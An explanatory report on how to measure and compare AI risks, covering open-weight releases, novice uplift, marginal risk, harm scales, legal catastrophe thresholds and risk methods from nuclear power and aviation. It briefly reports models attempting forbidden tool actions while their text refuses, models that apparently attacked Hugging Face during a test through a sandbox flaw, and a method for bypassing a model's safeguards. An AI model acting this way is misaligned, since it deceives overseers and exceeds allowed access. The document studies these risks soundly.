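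Similar test scores don't show that an open model is as safe to release as a closed one, because they don't measure what users can do to the open model afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI made available for download in August 2025. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI also retrained copies to be as harmful as possible and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability, so the release may have been safe.

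The clearest evidence that open models cause extra harm concerns images. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The evidence is thinner for other harms. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, but says it is unclear how much risk they add compared with closed models.

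A thief could also make a closed model open by stealing and releasing its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. Such a theft could suddenly raise the risk from a model without changing its training compute or test scores.

### The same answer for different people

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI helps people with little biology experience. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions both with and without AI models over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, tried longer computer-based tasks, each either with or without AI. Everyone could use the internet, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

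People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which means many participants weren't getting the most out of them. The sample was small, and participants did all the work on paper or on a computer. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which also required physical skills, found no significant gain from AI.

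Zhang and colleagues did not test experts with AI, so their results don't show how much it would help them. An expert with a laboratory and years of practice may learn less from an answer than a novice would, but be much better able to act on it. The same answer can therefore carry different risks even among people who want to cause harm. Anthropic said it widened Fable's biology safeguards partly because it was concerned about well-resourced malicious groups.

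A defender can use the same answer to reduce risk. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's testers report that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a program that exploits a known flaw in the core of Windows. A criminal could use such a program to break into computers without the fix, while a security team could use it to check that the fix works. TechSpot reports that about 150 organisations received an early version of Mythos from April onwards and found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems.

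Developers already choose their users with this in mind. Axios notes that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic again offers two versions of one model, and invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. By 30 November, verified security teams in the American public sector could also use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

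### From a chat window to a power grid

Somebody still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with access to a person's email or bank account can act by itself. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two using identical prompts. In a text-only chat, the model refused and committed no violations. With tools that could carry out actions, it committed violations in up to 85% of cases.

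A model can even refuse a request in its text while attempting the forbidden action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tests six models for this behaviour. When instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it attempted a forbidden action in 79.3% of the cases in which its text had refused. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the rate, but it still ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. The tests use prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. But the results show that a safety test of a chatbot does not reliably predict how the same model will behave as an agent.

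The risk also depends on where a model is used and who checks its output. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check 100,000 prescriptions, and it makes a dangerous mistake on one in a thousand. If a pharmacist reviews every result and catches 95% of the mistakes, five reach patients. Without that review, the same model would expose patients to 100 mistakes, twenty times as many. If the model instead switched parts of a power grid, its operator might worry less about the number of mistakes than about a single one that cut off a city.

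Engineers have long assessed a system's safety in the place where people will use it. A self-driving car, for example, may be safe on a dry motorway but not on an icy mountain road. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this approach "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

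### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a link to a harmful page. The email itself may look like any other urgent message from work, and the model that writes it is never shown the page. A developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. Disinformation raises a similar problem, because a campaign can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context itself.

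Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. They allow exceptions, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever the user intends, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse. They also say policymakers seem to have settled on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP "rather arbitrarily", with no meaningful basis for picking a figure.

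Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Cullen and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some dangers are properties of the model.

The attack on Hugging Face strengthens the reply. The models carried it out during a test, without any criminal or careless customer asking for it. The setting still mattered, because OpenAI had switched off its filters and the sandbox had a flaw. But another company that ran the same models with similar access might face a similar danger, so part of the risk would move with the models.

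Anthropic's treatment of biology supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not helping a bioterrorist. In June 2026 Anthropic came close to this by passing most of Fable's biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. A developer can therefore limit dangerous help, but doing so also turns away harmless researchers, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. To address this, Anthropic planned a version without those safeguards for selected biologists. That requires checking who the users are, which is the kind of context Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks.

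### Harm beyond what people could already do

Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulators to assess marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow:

Marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose a criminal group has a 2% chance of carrying out a major cyberattack this year. Company A releases a model that raises the chance to 5%, a marginal risk of 3 percentage points. A week later, company B releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards. The group already has A's model, so B's adds almost nothing. If B had released first, its model would have added the 3 points instead.

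A model's marginal risk can therefore depend on what competitors do. If a company publishes a dangerous model that anyone can download, other companies' safeguards against the same attack protect people less. Emissions are different, because a tonne from one power station doesn't make the next station's tonne harmless.

Marginal risk also differs by type of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual sexual images. The first finding may no longer hold, because no model in 2024 had found critical flaws on the scale that Mythos did in 2026, and open models now follow the leading closed ones within a year.

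Anthropic used an argument of this kind in a dispute with the US government. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method find a few minor, already known flaws, and it replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

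If so, the demonstration showed almost no marginal risk. But it would not show what the same method could do on harder tasks, where Fable might have a much larger lead over other models. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in restoring access. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions around the start of July without explaining them, so outsiders can't judge whether its concern was justified.

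Small increases in risk can also add up. If the chance of an attack starts at 2% and ten successive releases each raise it by half a percentage point, it reaches 7%. A regulator who compares each model only with the one before it might approve all ten, even though they would have rejected a single model that caused the whole increase. Bengio and colleagues warn about this problem. A regulator could avoid it by also comparing each model's risk with the level at a fixed starting date, much as climate scientists measure warming from the average temperature for 1850–1900.

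The comparison can also go out of date after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can retrain an open model and weaken its protections, so one comparison at release can't establish how much harm the model might do. It proposes setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new assessment. It also finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, so regulators often lack even an initial comparison.

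### Mercury and hot spots

Regulators have faced the problem of unequal units before. Mercury from coal power stations can damage a child's brain before birth, and some of it settles near the station that emitted it. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to control these emissions with cap-and-trade. EPA's *Clean Air Mercury Rule (CAMR)* describes a national market with a first cap of 38 tons, due to fall to 15 tons a year from 2018.

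Suppose two power stations each emit 100 kilograms of mercury a year. If one cuts its emissions to zero and sells its permits to the other, which then emits 200 kilograms, the national total stays the same. But a lake downwind of the second station may become a hot spot, where people who eat the fish take in far more mercury. New Jersey, 13 other states and several environmental groups raised this danger when they challenged the EPA rule allowing such trades, according to ABA Journal's *Appeals Court Compares EPA to Queen of Hearts, Strikes Down Mercury-Swap Rule*. Balbus (2008), then chief health scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense, objected that power stations could buy credits instead of installing mercury controls.

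A federal appeals court struck the rule down in February 2008 because the agency had not followed the legal procedure for removing power stations from its list of sources of hazardous pollution. The ruling therefore did not establish that mercury trading is always unsafe. Scientific American's *Bush Rules on Toxic Mercury from Power Plants Overturned* reports that the Supreme Court later declined to hear the industry's appeal. This left power stations under a part of the law that requires the strictest emission controls and lacks the flexibility of trading.

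Permits for training compute could create hot spots as well. Ten companies with permits for 10²⁵ FLOP each could sell them all to one company, which could train a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Total compute would stay under the cap, but the larger model might have a dangerous ability that none of the sellers' models would have had. The risk would rise further if the buyer published the weights or had poor security.

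Such differences are unlikely to average out across thousands of trades, because permits would not move at random. The companies that pay most for compute are likely to be those trying to build the most capable models. A regulator could demand more permits for riskier models, but it would first have to measure how much riskier they were.

Regulators could set limits for each model, as mercury rules do for each power station. That works best while the model stays on its developer's computers. Regulators can find a power station and the people who live downwind of it, but once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody knows where all the copies are.

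## Can bias, misuse, accidents and catastrophe share one scale?

Mercury regulators only had to compare amounts of mercury, but a single scale for AI would have to cover software wrongly rejecting a job applicant, a scammer using a cloned voice to take a pensioner's savings, and a catastrophe that kills much of humanity.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public guide to the collection, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomains include discrimination, leaks of private information, fraud, weapons, overreliance on chatbots, concentration of power and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Some of these risks cause others. The subdomain "competitive dynamics", for instance, covers companies or countries that race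 each other and release unsafe systems as a result. If one of those systems kills a hundred people, adding up all 24 subdomains could count the deaths twice, once under competitive dynamics and once under the system's failure.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives American policymakers a shorter list of six harms: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. These overlap too. A shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may invade customers' privacy to collect the data, overcharge them, and charge more to people of one race or religion. A single scale would need a unit that fits every kind of harm, a conversion rate for each kind, and a rule for harms that belong in several categories.

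### Deaths and healthy life-years

A death is easy to define, and officials usually record it whatever the cause. A count of deaths would cover a self-driving car crash, a failed power grid and a virus that a terrorist built with AI's help. It would miss almost all the harm from misinformation, biased decisions, lost privacy or automation, which seldom kill anyone directly.

Health economists use a broader measure that also counts illness and injury:

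Healthy life-years lost = years lost to early death + (years of ill health × severity weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death, and researchers base it on surveys of how people compare conditions. With a reference lifespan of 80 years, a death at 15 counts as 65 lost years and a death at 75 counts as five. Suppose a chatbot leaves 10,000 teenagers depressed for six months, and depression has a weight of 0.4. Together they lose 2,000 healthy life-years, about as many as if 31 of them had died at 15, even though the death count would be zero.

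Psychological harm is hard to measure even on this scale. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that heavy use can look like addiction, that the companies under suspicion often control the data on how people use their products, and that many other things affect mental health. The scale also leaves out most of the harms that a count of deaths leaves out. For example, a woman rejected by a biased hiring tool loses no healthy years unless the rejection makes her ill.

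### Money

Money already covers a wide range of harms, since courts award damages in it and insurers use it to set premiums. It suits fraud best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, though that total includes crimes committed without AI.

To put deaths on the same scale, economists use the value of a statistical life:

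Value of a statistical life = what a person will pay for a small cut in risk ÷ the size of the cut

If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists often estimate this figure from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, and American agencies use values a little above $10 million. The figure values small reductions in risk, not a particular person's life, and few people would accept $10 million in return for certain death. Agencies generally use one figure for everybody, so that rich people's lives don't count for more because they can pay more for safety.

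Money is a poor measure of discrimination. If a biased tool rejects the best applicant for a $60,000 job, she loses the salary but someone else earns it. National income falls only by the difference in how well they do the work, and the unfairness isn't counted.

Privacy has a similar problem. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a $50 million settlement by Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that copied billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. Even if it copied only two billion, the settlement comes to 2.5 cents per photograph. That figure reflects what lawyers could win, and it is a poor measure of what it is like to live in a city where the police can identify any face.

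On a scale based on money, concentrated power could even count as a benefit. If one company's AI doubled a country's output and let the company's owners dictate to the government, the scale would show an enormous gain.

### Severity levels

A scale of severity levels can include harms that have no natural unit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The scale covers discrimination, privacy and power, but not harm to animals or to AI systems themselves.

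The scale is ordinal, so it ranks outcomes without showing how far apart they are. "Severe" physical harm begins at about 100 deaths and ends at a million, so an accident that kills 200 people gets the same rating as one that kills 900,000. A financial loss of $50 billion has no level, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the "catastrophic" threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

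Averages of such levels can hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. False information and dangerous capabilities scored almost the same, at 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

Each level also implicitly treats different kinds of harm as equally severe. Saeri and colleagues use a scale that puts a permanent authoritarian regime on the same level as one million deaths, but they concede that it might belong with 100 million. They used the best existing scale they could find, and think experts would need a separate study to agree on a better one.

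### A tiny chance of eight billion deaths

Even if everyone agreed to count only deaths, the total would depend on the chance of the worst outcome. Risk analysts usually calculate expected deaths by multiplying the number of deaths by their probability. The table does this for an event that kills all eight billion people. Its last column uses the rule of three to show how many years would have to pass without such an event to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance is no higher than the one listed.

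| Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Years of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 30 million |

Suppose all other AI harms kill 5,000 people a year. If the annual chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000, extinction makes up 94% of expected deaths, and a regulator should put nearly all its effort into preventing it. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, that share falls to 14%, and ordinary accidents matter much more. The regulator cannot determine which of these chances is right from experiments or historical records.

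The same uncertainty affects spending. A safety programme that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth would save 8,000 expected lives a year in the first case, at $125,000 each, but only 80 in the second, at $12.5 million each. If a life is worth $10 million, the programme is well worth its cost in the first case but not in the second.

Measuring risk in life-years or money doesn't help, because both multiply the same unknown probability by a different number. Money has the further problem that the value of a statistical life is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and was never meant for the loss of everyone. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, more than 600 times what the world produces in a year.

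The legal scholar Noam Kolt observes that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. He wants them to give more weight to worst-case outcomes when they compare the costs and benefits of AI rules. This is a reasonable response to a habit of ignoring disasters, but the probability of a catastrophe is still unknown. If a regulator counts each death in a catastrophe twice, the expected total becomes 160,000 or 1,600, still a hundredfold difference.

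### How far apart the estimates are

Without measurements, regulators can only ask people for their judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who were asked about extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power.

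| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |

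If the chance stayed the same every year until 2100, and exactly a tenth of humanity died, the estimates of 2% and 10% would amount to about 220,000 and 1.1 million expected deaths a year. Both estimates are median answers, which don't show most of the disagreement between individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates by well-known figures, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and notes that others put the risk at effectively zero. Many of these estimates have no time limit, and some are for extinction while others are for a permanent loss of control.

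Estimates of expected deaths also depend on the choice of average. In the 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. Such estimates would normally use the mean, so a worried minority can have a large effect on the total.

Similar questions can also produce inconsistent answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21.5% chance that one of their 24 risks alone would cause, by 2030, an outcome with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Part of the gap may come from Saeri and colleagues' broader definition, which includes intangible harm. Their experts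 also rated only risks in their own fields, and the researchers warn that volunteers for such surveys may be unusually worried.

### Scales fixed by law

Legislators can create a scale by writing one into law. California's SB 53 treats 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in property damage as equal grounds for calling a risk catastrophic. Under the text in AGORA, the harm must also come from a single incident, so ten incidents that each killed 40 people would not qualify, but one that killed 51 could.

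The model must also have done something on a short list, such as giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere doesn't count. The definition would exclude a hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million applicants and a company that used AI to take over a country's politics without violence or theft.

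An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people instead of 50, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York made the same change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the final one as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion. Both states halved the number of people but kept the same sum of money, which doubled the amount of damage treated as equal to one victim.

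| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' "catastrophic" level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53, earlier version | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as passed | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute's major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

Using these definitions to convert deaths into dollars gives answers that differ by a factor of 20,000. Nobody proposed the thresholds as exchange rates, and they can serve their purpose without being exchange rates. SB 53 also counts a serious injury the same as a death.

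The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of harms than California does, but uses fewer numbers. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and classes hiring software as high-risk because it can affect people's careers. Its definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious damage to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death qualifies, and in principle so does a single case of unlawful discrimination, but the Act gives officials no way to work out how many breaches of rights are as bad as a death.

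### Are some harms beyond comparison?

Some people would object to a common scale even if everybody agreed on the conversion rates. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) argues that a common measure turns differences of kind into differences of amount. This makes decisions easier to compare and defend, but people tend to lose sight of what the measure leaves out. Espeland had studied a proposed Arizona dam that would have flooded a Yavapai community's land. Planners were ready to put a price on the land, but the residents refused to treat it as something with a price, because it was part of who they were.

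Carbon markets have met the same objection. *The commensurability of carbon* describes controversy over using carbon as a universal measure of value, which would bring together areas that some people consider morally distinct, such as the environment and economic development.

Philosophers such as Joseph Raz make a stronger claim, that some values cannot be ranked on a single measure. Suppose a city can afford only one of two programmes. One would prevent a death each year from faulty medical software, and the other would stop the police from using AI to track 50,000 residents. An official thinks hard and finds neither better. If the programmes were equal, any small improvement to one should make it better. But if the medical programme would also prevent one broken arm a year, the official may still be unable to choose. On a numerical scale, two things are either equal or one is higher, so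 if neither is true of these programmes, no such scale can rank them.

A sceptic can reply that one programme really is better and the official just doesn't know which. This is hard to disprove, because not knowing which of two options is better may feel exactly the same as facing two that can't be ranked.

A more practical reply is that the city has to choose how to spend its money. If it funds the medical programme, it gives up the residents' privacy to save a life, whether or not anybody wrote down an exchange rate between the two. Governments make such choices in every budget, and an explicit rate at least lets voters see and challenge them.

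Nobody can avoid choosing between programmes, but a choice between two of them shows only how somebody ranked that pair on that occasion. A common currency for risk needs an exchange rate between harms that holds across thousands of choices by different people, yet legislators in California doubled the rate they were using while drafting a single bill.

### Separate scales with separate limits

A regulator could keep several scales and set a limit on each instead of converting every harm into one unit, much as governments could limit carbon dioxide and methane separately. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that rates incidents on ten kinds of harm, each with its own levels. Mylius does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". Saeri and colleagues adapted these scales for their survey but asked for one combined rating, which requires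 that equivalence.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes a legal argument for treating these harms separately. It warns of "regulatory overaggregation", in which lawmakers group unlike problems together and then write rules that fit none of them well. It prefers the approach the United States takes to intellectual property, with separate laws for copyright, patents and trademarks. ICLE wants less AI regulation overall, but its argument also applies to a regulator who wants strict limits on each kind of harm.

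Forecasters already use different units for different harms. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths in numbers of people, cybercrime in dollars and authoritarian rule in numbers of countries. Its experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. They also see a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. A government could set a limit for each of these harms without converting them all to dollars.

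Some of the scales would measure harm much better than others. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, separates tangible harms such as injury from intangible ones such as lost privacy, and notes that tangible harms are easier to detect and give more consistent data. Mylius's tool rates severity with a language model. Spot checks suggested that its ratings differed from a person's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents, and more often for harms without a numerical measure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, a later version of the tool that covers 13 kinds of harm, still can't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

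Even one kind of harm may need more than one scale. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 in group A but 20 in group B have the required training. A tool that accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups will accept 50 people from group A and 32 from group B. The tool meets a definition of fairness that requires equal error rates but fails one that requires equal acceptance rates.

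| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 50% | 32% |
| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The tool is fair by one definition, because it makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but biased by another, because it accepts far more people from group A. The employer could even this out by accepting more people from group B, but the error rates would then be unequal. A regulator who wanted to limit bias would first have to choose a definition, and could not make that choice by measurement.

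Separate limits can also conflict. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of models that anyone can download, which spread power more widely but make it harder to stop malicious users. A company that scans every private conversation for signs of fraud may stay within its limit on financial harm by exceeding its limit on lost privacy. A regulator could allow it to scan only for requests about weapons, which would protect most people's privacy but leave more fraud undetected.

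## How do nuclear power, aviation and other industries put numbers on risk?

Older industries rarely compare unlike harms. Nuclear engineers count damaged reactor cores, aircraft designers count failures that could bring down an airliner, and banks count losses on loans. People can at least partly check these numbers against experience. Researchers have recently begun applying the same methods to AI.

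### Nuclear power

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and without cooling it can melt. The core damage frequency is how many times a year engineers expect such serious damage at one reactor. The large early release frequency covers only accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, from What is Nuclear, gives the American goals as 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release.

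Both figures are proxies for the risk to people living near a plant. Under the US safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. To check a plant against these goals directly, engineers would have to model the wind, the evacuation and the health of everyone exposed. EPRI, a research institute for the American power industry, notes that this takes far more work than calculating the two frequencies. Regulators therefore use core damage as a stand-in for cancer deaths and large early releases for immediate deaths.

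Engineers calculate these frequencies by probabilistic risk assessment, often with a fault tree. They start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If several independent failures must all happen, they multiply the probabilities. If either of two independent failures is enough, they use:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Here is a small tree, with invented figures, for core damage after a power cut. The plant has two diesel generators, and each fails 5% of the time.

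| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The grid stops supplying the plant | Once in 25 years | 0.04 a year |
| Both generators fail separately | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| One cause, such as a flood, disables both | Estimated directly | 0.001 |
| Backup power fails either way | 0.0025 + 0.001 − (0.0025 × 0.001) | about 0.0035 |
| Batteries run out before power returns | Estimated directly | 0.1 |
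| Core damage | 0.04 × 0.0035 × 0.1 | 0.000014 a year |

This sequence would damage the core about once in 71,000 years, which is well within the American goal. A real assessment adds up many such sequences, including burst pipes and fires. Analysts then use an event tree to trace what could happen after the core is damaged. If the building around it fails early in one case out of ten, the large early release frequency for this sequence is 1.4 in a million per year.

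The calculation's weak point is its assumption that failures are independent. If whatever cuts off the grid also floods the generators half the time, the estimated frequency rises to once in 500 years, 20 times the goal. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant's grid connection and the resulting tsunami flooded most of its generators.

Engineers take the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators from records of tests and breakdowns. They can also roughly check their estimate of a plant's total risk against actual accidents. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is worse than the American goal, though the reactors had very different designs. Even with all this evidence, the policy of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, is to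 use the safety goals to write general rules, not to decide whether to license a particular plant.

### The sievert

Radiation safety has the closest relative of CO2e. X-rays, gamma rays and alpha particles do different amounts of damage, and some organs are more vulnerable than others. The sievert puts all these exposures on one scale:

Effective dose = Σ (tissue weight × radiation weight × absorbed dose)

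The absorbed dose, measured in grays, is the energy that a kilogram of tissue takes in. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) sets the weights for each type of radiation and tissue. X-rays and gamma rays have a radiation weight of 1, and alpha particles have 20. The tissue weights total 1 for the whole body, with 0.12 for the lungs and 0.01 for the skin.

Radon gas gives off alpha particles. If a person's lungs absorb 1 milligray from them, the effective dose is 0.12 × 20 × 1, or 2.4 millisieverts. Someone whose whole body absorbs 2.4 milligrays of gamma rays gets the same effective dose, so the two exposures count as equally harmful on this scale. The ICRP puts the added cancer risk at about 5.5% per sievert, so either person's added risk is about 1 in 7,600.

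Like the GWP, these weights combine measurement with agreement, and experts revise them. In 2007 the ICRP raised the weight for breast tissue from 0.05 to 0.12 and cut that for the reproductive organs from 0.20 to 0.08. As a result, the calculated effective dose from the same breast X-ray more than doubled.

Much of the evidence on how radiation affects cancer risk comes from decades of research on survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most people receive much lower doses, at which any extra cancers are too few to detect. Regulators assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, so ten people who receive 10 millisieverts each face the same total risk as one person who receives 100. The ICRP warns against using this assumption to predict deaths from tiny doses spread over millions of people. The sievert also doesn't cover radiation sickness, which follows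 a large dose within hours or weeks.

The sievert works as a common unit because different radiation exposures do the same kind of harm. Regulators can disagree about whether alpha particles should have a weight of 20 or 10, but they don't have to weigh cancer against an unfair job rejection, as a common unit for AI risk would require.

### Aviation

For airliners in the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the risk equally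 among them.

No airline can confirm such a small number by flying. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to log them. Designers instead combine the failure rates of parts. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours on average.

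As with the generators, a shared cause of failure can invalidate the calculation. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. Human behaviour is even harder to quantify. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in a new control system on the 737 MAX. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

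### Chemical plants and other major hazards

Regulators of chemical plants use two measures of risk. The first, individual risk, is the yearly chance that an accident kills a person at a particular spot. If a plant releases toxic gas on average once every 10,000 years, and each release has a 5% chance of killing a person in the nearest house, the individual risk there is 5 in a million a year.

Many regulators set a limit of one in a million a year. The UK's nuclear regulator sets two limits, and calls a risk above one in 10,000 unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between such limits, companies usually have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for further safety measures until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

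Individual risk is the same whether the plant has one neighbour or 5,000, so regulators also draw a curve of frequency (F) against number of deaths (N). Each point shows how often they expect an accident that kills at least N people. A Dutch guideline sets the limit at:

F = 0.001 ÷ N²

The formula allows an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with at least 100 deaths only once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare, so the guideline treats one large disaster as worse than several small ones that kill the same number of people in total.

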